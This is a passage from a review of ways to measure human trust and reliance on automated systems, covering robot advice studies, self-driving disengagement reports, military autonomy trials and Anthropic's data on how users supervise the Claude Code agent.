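| Robot right, operator wrong | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Robot wrong, operator right | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both operators switch to the robot's answer in 13 of their 26 disagreements and end up agreeing with it on 87 rooms, so they have the same switch rate and the same agreement rate. But D ends with 72 + 12 + 7 = 91 right answers and E with 72 + 6 + 1 = 79, one fewer than E would have had without the robot.

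Ten of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ignores the first answer. Under this view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. D ends up agreeing with 3 of the robot's 10 wrong recommendations and E with 9, but both totals include the two rooms that each operator would have got wrong without advice.

Another ten studies use the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, and it produces two numbers:

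relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the advice was right and the person's first answer was wrong

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the advice was wrong and the person's first answer was right.

D scores 12 / 18 = 67% and 7 / 8 = 88%, while E scores 6 / 18 = 33% and 1 / 8 = 13%. A person who always gives way to the machine would score 100% and 0%, and one who never does would score the reverse, so scoring high on both requires telling good advice from bad.

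The remaining two studies use Cabitza and colleagues' dominance view to assess whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the person's decisions. This view labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, including the odd case in which the person and the machine agree on the right answer and the person then abandons it.

Researchers have not settled on one set of formulas, and the review itself defines over-reliance in two ways. The first is following incorrect advice, which D does in 3 / 10 = 30% of the cases where she could. The second, in the review's list of formulas, is the number of right first answers that became wrong because of the advice, divided by all the initial disagreements, which gives 1 / 26 = 4% for D. Anyone comparing over-reliance across studies has to check which version each study used.

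Unlike the cooperation rate, these measures require the researcher to know the right answers. The appropriateness view also requires her to collect each participant's first answer, as the switch rate does. Twenty of the 22 studies used this design. It suits a decision about whether to search a room, but an operator cannot drive a corridor by hand first and then let the robot drive it for comparison. The studies also relied mostly on laypeople and crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise, so they provide little evidence about trained operators.

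The measures also become less precise as the machine improves. D's self-reliance of 88% comes from eight rooms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 98%. If the robot were right 99% of the time, an operator like D would need about 1,000 rooms to get eight cases where the robot was wrong and she was right. A researcher could plant extra mistakes to get more cases, but people might then notice that the robot was less reliable and trust it less.

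### Expected loss

The acceptance rates treat every mistake as equally bad, although letting a robot bump into a chair matters less than letting it fall down the stairs. Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, proposed a measure that takes the stakes into account. Their relative expected loss is

REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K,

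where n is the number of trials and K is the number of times the operator overrode the robot. Each PC is the expected loss from leaving the robot in control on one trial. The paper does not define P and C separately, but they presumably mean the probability of a failure and its cost. If a robot has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost 50 points, the expected loss is 5 points.

The measure is easier to understand with four invented operators, two of whom have a risky robot and two a safe one.

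| | Total expected loss | Overrides | REL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky robot, few overrides | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Risky robot, many overrides | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Safe robot, few overrides | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Safe robot, many overrides | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

The first operator has a high REL because she rarely intervenes even though the robot is risky, which Freedy and colleagues call over-trust. The last operator has a low REL because she keeps interrupting a safe robot, which they call under-trust. The two in the middle match their overrides to the risk, which Freedy and colleagues call proper trust.

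The formula cannot score an operator who never overrides the robot, because K is then zero, even though she may overtrust it the most. It also leaves out how well the operator would do by hand. In the first example, taking a decision back made sense because people got 80% of those decisions right. If they had got only 30% right, B would have done better to leave all 100 to the robot, whatever the expected loss.

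Freedy and colleagues tried the measure on one person, who controlled a simulated ground vehicle whose competence varied. They plotted expected loss against overrides, saw three clusters of trials and named them after the three kinds of trust. They did no statistical analysis and presented the result as something to test later. From their description of the graph, they had divided the expected loss on one axis by the number of overrides, so trials with many overrides would tend to move towards the "under-trust" corner regardless of the operator's judgement. They suggested using an expert's cluster as the standard for training others, which would work only if the expert's trust were well calibrated.

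A larger experiment in the same paper shows why a trust rating is hard to compare with a robot's ability. Twelve young adults guided a simulated vehicle that had to find and shoot six enemies. Each person did five trials at each level of firing competence (low, medium and high). Average rated trust in the low-competence vehicle rose from 58 to 78 over the five trials, while trust in the medium- and high-competence vehicles stayed at about 85 and 90. The low-competence vehicle had not improved, so the rise looks like growing overtrust.

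But the operators had learned to drive the vehicle closer to its targets, where it shot more accurately, and their missions became shorter. They may have been rating how well it worked under their supervision. Freedy and colleagues suggest instead that operators who know a vehicle will make mistakes come to trust it to make them. In that sense, a person can trust a bad robot highly and still be calibrated, because she knows what it will do.

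The operators' driving also suggests undertrust. Those who started with the low-competence vehicle drove the better ones by hand over longer distances than those who started with a good one. Their first experience seems to have made them slow to notice improvement, although 12 people spread over six possible vehicle orders is very little evidence.

### Watching the robot and walking away

Two operators each leave a robot's autonomy on for an hour. One watches the camera feed throughout. The other does paperwork in the next room and glances at the feed every 20 minutes. If nothing goes wrong, their logs are identical. But suppose the robot turns towards an open stairwell and takes one minute to reach it. The first operator stops it. The second has only a 5% chance of glancing at the feed during that minute.

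Complacency means monitoring a system less than it needs because one assumes that it is working. Parasuraman and Riley treat monitoring failures as a possible result of misuse. The factors they list are workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. Only some of these would affect monitoring through trust. For example, an operator may miss a failure even without overtrusting the robot, because its warning light is tiny.

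People who tend to trust machines do not seem to be bad at monitoring them. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say the idea needs further research.

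Researchers can distinguish operators who watch the robot from those who walk away by recording where people look, how often they check the robot's work, and how fast they respond when it fails. Each of these adds information to autonomy-on time, but none measures trust directly.

Gaze fits the simplest theory best, because both Muir and Moray's operators and the people in the car with automated parking watched the automation less when they trusted it more. But an operator may look at a camera feed because she is searching for a victim, and then her gaze doesn't measure her trust in the robot's driving. She may also look at the feed and still miss a failure.

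Response time is useful only when something fails, so a good robot provides few chances to measure it. A slow response can mean that the operator was not watching or that she was unsure what she saw. Slower responses also do not always go with greater trust. In the slalom experiment, people who had heard more warnings responded more slowly despite trusting the robot less.

### Hesitating before accepting

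A person can also hesitate over a machine's answer and then accept it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained deliberate errors. Participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The summary task had 11 errors and the travel advice had 20. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the chatbot's errors carried over into people's final work, and used a browser extension to log clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

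In the travel task, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary and travel tasks, some people with low overreliance first scrolled through the task page without using the chatbot, which Liu and colleagues interpret as careful reading.

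In one pattern linked to high overreliance, people seemed doubtful. They paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then adopted the chatbot's answer anyway. A researcher who measured trust by response time would have classified them as cautious. They may have been trying to check the answer, but they asked the chatbot itself, which the researchers had instructed to justify its errors. An operator who doubts a robot's position and checks it on the robot's own map has the same problem, because the check relies on the system in doubt.

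The links between behaviour and overreliance are tentative. Liu and colleagues sorted short stretches of activity into 154 groups, kept the 54 that passed their tests, and found significantly high or low overreliance in 18. The hesitation pattern comes from the logs of only nine people. The researchers set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help, so some of the copying may reflect time pressure more than confidence in its answers.

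### Whether checking means distrust

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) tested whether people check less as they trust more, as researchers assume when they treat checking as a sign of distrust. The survey asked 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The responses to the two questions were uncorrelated (r = 0.01, 95% CI −0.15 to 0.17). About two-thirds said they double-checked, and 37% said they trusted the answers.

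Pyae argues that checking is a routine that people can combine with trust. One respondent called the chatbot a "Teammate without judgment but you have to double check with it". Sixty-eight percent said they always checked facts, but only 37% always checked creative ideas. People who preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it carried them out trusted it slightly more, if anything (r = 0.19), but the correlation was not significant in a second, rank-based test. A researcher who counted requests for approval as distrust might therefore be counting a sign of trust.

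The survey's correlation of 0.01 is weaker evidence that trust and checking are unrelated than it appears. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every scaled question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey also measured trust and checking with one question each. If each question had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of −0.47 would appear as −0.28, which is inside that interval. The respondents were mostly young students of technical subjects, and they reported their own checking.

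Even so, there is good reason to expect that how often operators check a robot won't always match how much they trust it, because checking takes time. Suppose an operator thinks a robot is 99% likely to be right that a room is empty. A mistake would delay the team by 30 minutes, and looking at the camera feed takes 10 seconds. If she doesn't look, she expects to lose 1% of 30 minutes, or 18 seconds, so she should look although she trusts the robot almost completely. If she instead had to spend 5 minutes walking to the room, checking would be worthwhile only if she thought the robot had more than a 1 in 6 chance of being wrong. An operator with 90% trust would therefore skip the 5-minute walk, while one with 99% trust would still take the 10-second look.

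Raees and Papangelis report a similar pattern for advice from AI. People are less likely to over-rely on it when a right answer is worth much more than the effort of finding one, as when they write an email to their boss. Some studies in the review also reduced inappropriate reliance by getting people to think harder about the advice. Showing people how uncertain the AI was had no clear effect.

A researcher can learn more about calibration from which outputs a person checks than from how many. Suppose a robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 reports. One operator checks 60 reports at random and sees about 6 of the mistakes. Another checks only 20 reports, all from dark or smoky rooms, and sees 9. The number of checks would suggest that the first operator distrusts the robot three times as much, but the second has a better idea of when not to trust it.

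## The measures in the field: vehicles, soldiers and AI agents

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't program a machine's mistakes or keep the workload constant. They often have to use logs that others kept for another purpose. For more than ten years, for example, a California state regulator collected reports of people taking over from self-driving cars, but it did so to learn about the road tests, not about trust.

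### Disengagement reports in California

In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The DMV calls these events disengagements. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025.

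The reports exclude simulations, private roads, tests in other states and systems that a driver must supervise all the time. Companies also do not have to report disengagements for vehicles that run under a deployment permit, which they get after testing. The reports may therefore leave out a company's most mature vehicles.

Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives the average distance between takeovers, which is the equivalent for cars of measuring how long autonomy stays on. If two companies test equally good cars, but company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure and company B tells them to wait until something goes wrong, company A will probably report a shorter average distance.

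| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Takeovers after a system failure | 5 | 5 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 45 | 5 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per system failure | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The whole difference comes from the instructions, though it makes B's cars look five times as good, or B's drivers seem to trust them five times as much. The DMV says that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

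It also matters whether the person or the car ended the autonomy. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues classify each change of control by who started it and who ends up driving. A driver who takes the wheel unprompted may distrust the car, while one who takes it at the car's request is complying. In their simulator study, 20 people answered trivia questions on a tablet while a car drove them through five events, such as a work zone and a sharp curve. One version of the automation asked the driver to take over at two events, and a less capable version asked at all five. A driver who obeyed every request would take over three more times with the less capable version, even if she trusted both equally.

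The DMV has now abandoned the measure. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others over the following months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old requirement covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report other events, including hard braking and driverless vehicles that get stuck.

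Under the new rules, companies A and B would report the same number of failures, which is what a safety regulator needs. But the new figures will be even less useful for measuring trust, because the rules remove precautionary takeovers, which depend most on how much the driver trusts the car. The figures will still depend partly on the driver, because a failure counts only if she takes over. If she trusts the car so much that she misses the failure, the company has no takeover to report, although it would still have to report any crash.

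### F-16 pilots and a system that takes over from them

On the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, the pilot flies and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger.

Autonomy-on time has two very different values for a system like this. Suppose pilots fly 1,000 missions of 90 minutes with the system switched on, and it takes control once, for 5 seconds. The system was on for 100% of the flying time but flew the aircraft for about 0.0001% of it. The first figure is weak evidence of trust, since a pilot can leave the system on without ever depending on it. The second depends on how often pilots get into trouble.

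A count of successful rescues is no better as a measure of trust. By 2017 the system had four confirmed "saves", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides. A save shows that the system worked, but not whether the pilot trusted it, because the pilot did not choose to hand over control at that moment.

The Air Force therefore asked pilots what they thought of Auto-GCAS. According to the slides, the system had been in development since at least 1983 and met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. The developers tried to build trust by interviewing and surveying pilots, making the system more transparent and revising the design repeatedly. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a field study and a large survey of what people thought of Auto-GCAS and newer forms of autonomy. It also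 mentions the first save of an F-16, in Syria.

Researchers studied two groups of pilots with different experience of the system. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) examined experimental test pilots. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined operational fighter pilots, who were already flying with the system.

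Test pilots can trigger the system on purpose and see what it does. Only four saves have been confirmed across the fleet, so nearly all operational pilots must have formed their opinions without being saved by it. If both groups left it on for every flight, their logs would be identical, even though the test pilots' trust would be based on much better evidence.

### Soldiers who kept doing the job by hand

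*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in crewed vehicles controlled armed robotic vehicles during live-fire gunnery and training exercises. The soldiers had practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles, but they chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology.

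This looks like disuse caused by distrust, and the questionnaire results fit that interpretation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who operated the robotic vehicles rated them 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability. The gunners rated them higher, at 3.50 and 2.00, but still below the neutral point of 4.

Brewer and colleagues also report that the robotic vehicles had technical problems and a speed limit in autonomous mode. Suppose a vehicle must reach a firing position 3 kilometres away, and travels at 10 km/h by itself or 30 km/h under a soldier's control. The trip takes 18 minutes in autonomous mode and 6 minutes with the soldier driving, so a soldier in a hurry would have a good reason to drive even if she trusted the autonomy completely.

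Brewer and colleagues do not count the tasks soldiers did by hand or the time the vehicles spent driving themselves, so readers cannot calculate autonomy-on time or check whether the soldiers with the lowest trust ratings used the autonomy least. Team performance would not have been a substitute for these measures, because three of the four robotic vehicle crews scored at least 600 out of 700 points in the gunnery exercise despite the low trust ratings.

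The gunners also rated the driving autonomy as a problem, although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. If so, one operator's bad experience could lower a whole crew's ratings but change only that operator's log.

A later Army programme had trouble with both kinds of measure. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from tabletop war games to live fire. In one event, 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from drones until all three drones broke. Mezzacappa and colleagues call this an important data point on soldiers' trust. The breakages may well have affected what the soldiers thought of the drones, but they only censor the data on autonomy-on time, since nobody knows how long the soldiers would have kept using drones that worked.

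The researchers were also developing a questionnaire about trust in weapons, because existing ones did not cover combat. When they analysed which answers went together, one group of positive trust questions pointed in the opposite direction from what they expected. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, perhaps because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

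### Operators who learned to hold back

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* provides better behavioural data, because the researchers recorded which mode the robots were in during search-and-rescue missions. They first analysed four one-hour cave missions, in which operators steered robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the time. They then ran twelve 30-minute missions on an outdoor course, where teams of three or four robots searched for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin.

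Two expert operators took part. In each session, an operator first supervised a mission in which he could intervene freely, then watched the robots search the same course on their own. During the second mission he could only start the robots and confirm the objects they found, while safety staff followed the robots and could stop them to prevent an accident.

When the operators could intervene, the robots spent 70% of the mission in "directed autonomy", in which they drove themselves but the operator could assign tasks or mark areas to search first. They spent 12% in full autonomy and 1.25% under manual control. That leaves about 17% for the only other category, emergency stop, which includes time robots spent waiting to start.

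The autonomy was on 82% of the time if directed autonomy counts as "on", and 12% if only full autonomy counts. An operator who directs a robot towards an unexplored tunnel still relies on it to find its way there, so the higher figure is probably the better proxy for trust.

The paper also reports that operators spent an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds driving robots by hand, or 7.6% of the mission, which is about six times the other figure for manual control. One percentage may be based on the length of the mission and the other on the combined time of all the robots. But with three robots, that would only reduce 7.6% to about 2.5%, which explains only part of the gap.

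Intervention helped mostly in one pair of missions. Teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots alone found 81 (which seems to include two the operator confirmed after time ran out). Seven of the nine extra objects came from that pair, in which an obstacle narrowed a passage and the robots got stuck when they were on their own. Scores were similar in routine conditions.

The operators said that watching the robots search alone had increased their trust and made them less likely to intervene in future. One had expected the robots to run out of time because of the paths they chose, but they covered the ground quickly. He concluded that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". An operator recalled an earlier cave mission in which he and a colleague lost confidence in the autonomy, took control and caused the robots to roll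 over, damaging them.

Operators who take over never see what the robot would have done. In these missions they were not allowed to take over, so they saw how the robots performed alone, which was usually nearly as well. If the operators left the autonomy on longer afterwards, this would probably reflect greater and better calibrated trust.

The evidence is limited because the researchers report what the operators said about future missions, not whether they did hold back. Each operator had also already taken part in about 100 missions, so they are very unlike a firefighter using the robots for the first time. And they may have had reasons to hold back other than trust. An operator who has learned that taking control can tip a robot over might leave it alone because she has less confidence in her own driving. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights with an optionally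 piloted aircraft, and discuss how people's trust thresholds can change as well as their trust.

### How long a coding agent works

Most of the laboratory studies had tens or hundreds of participants, but a software company can record almost every use of its product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Much of the analysis covers Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands for a user.

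Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

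Only one of the three endings is a takeover. If Claude finishes in 45 seconds, we know only that the user was willing to wait at least that long, so a short median turn isn't evidence that users trust the agent too little. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It contrasts the longest turns with an estimate that one of its models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But it acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate measures how difficult a task is and turn length measures how long the agent runs.

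The rise in the 99.9th percentile could reflect growing trust among the heaviest users, which Anthropic lists as one of several possible causes. It argues that better models alone would have produced a jump at each model release, whereas the rise was smooth. Users may also have given Claude bigger tasks, which would lengthen turns, while faster models and agents that work in parallel would shorten them. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, and it measures trust even less directly.

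Anthropic suggests that the longest turns later became shorter because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Either change could have this effect without anyone trusting Claude less.

### Why approvals and interruptions point opposite ways

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40% of sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

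If auto-approval measures trust, trust doubled with experience. If interruptions measure distrust, distrust nearly doubled too.

Anthropic's explanation is that users changed how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can correct Claude before it acts, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who approves nothing in advance has to interrupt if she wants to stop it. This change alone could produce both trends. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that every session has the same number of turns. The overall rates would be

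new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

In this example, nobody becomes more likely to interrupt within either mode. The 1% and 21% are invented to match the totals, and Anthropic does not give separate rates for the two modes. The gap between them is large, so other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have harder tasks and a better sense of when to step in. Their turns may also be longer. A user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns would interrupt about 9% of 1.8-minute turns if her chance of stepping in were the same every minute.

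The rise in auto-approval has other explanations too. Anthropic calls it gradual, "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that the default steers new users towards approving each action, so some may just have got round to changing a setting. The experienced users may also be a different mix of people from the new ones. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anybody who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. If 20 of 100 new users always auto-approved and 80 never did, and 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reached 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve would rise from 20% to 40% without anybody changing their behaviour.

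### Why people interrupted

Claude inferred why users interrupted from a sample of 500,000 interruptions and the sessions around them. Anthropic did not ask the users themselves. The last column of the table is an interpretation of each reason.

| Inferred reason | Share of interruptions | Sign of doubt about Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
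| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Sometimes |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% | Not necessarily |
| To change the requirements | 5% | No |
| Reasons that Anthropic does not list | 32% | Unknown |

The first row includes both users who correct their own instruction, for example by adding a missing file name, and users who correct Claude by pointing out a bug. At least 12% of interruptions, those in the third and fifth rows, have no clear connection with distrust. Counting every interruption as a loss of trust would be the same mistake as counting a battery change as a takeover.

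Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt. If it stops to ask a question after two minutes, the data can't show whether the user would have interrupted after three.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people intervened less because Claude was succeeding more, their growing reliance on it was justified. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The fall in interventions per session also cannot be compared directly with the rise in interruptions per turn, because a session can contain many turns.

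Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. This is more plausible than the idea that people trust agents more with harder work. Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. People who can undo nearly everything an agent does risk little by leaving it alone, so their behaviour is weak evidence of trust.

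### Who does the counting

Anthropic reports on its own product and benefits if people believe that users trust it. It also concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. These interests do not make the figures wrong, and the company acknowledges many of their weaknesses. The data come from one provider, and the Claude Code results come mostly from software engineering, where people can easily test the agent's work. Claude made the classifications, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

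Outsiders cannot easily check the results. Latent Space, a newsletter, points out that Anthropic's access to the records lets it calculate measures that nobody else has. Others have repeated the findings with fewer qualifications. Digital Watch's headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, presents trust as an established fact, although Anthropic's study did not measure trust with a questionnaire.

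In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) added figures from about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It counted the actions Claude took after each instruction, a measure of autonomy that does not depend on Claude's speed. Claude took about 5 actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert.

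Experts may give instructions that Claude can follow for longer without asking a question, so a higher number of actions does not necessarily mean they trust Claude more. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other differences, each of the four steps from novice to expert raised the number of actions by 9%, or 41% in total (1.09⁴ = 1.41). The raw increase was 140%, so most of it came from differences other than expertise.

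Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also reports figures on Claude Code, but they come from a company outside Anthropic that analyses its customers' software work. The median turn lasted 1 minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The median is less informative than it looks, because the formula adds one minute to every turn, so 1 minute is the lowest possible value. The long turns include waiting time, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

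Jellyfish also found that the longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after a new model came out, then settled near 90. This conflicts with the smooth rise that Anthropic based its argument about capability on. Jellyfish thinks users were exploring what the new model could do and coming to trust it, but people testing a model's limits may leave it running because they do not yet know whether to trust it.

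In 83% of Jellyfish's longest turns, people were active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Part of this difference comes from turn length alone, since a user who types for one minute is active for half of a two-minute turn but only about 1% of a 94-minute one. Jellyfish also cannot distinguish a user interrupting the agent from one adding information, so it is impossible to tell from its data whether the people who left the agent running longest also stopped it most.
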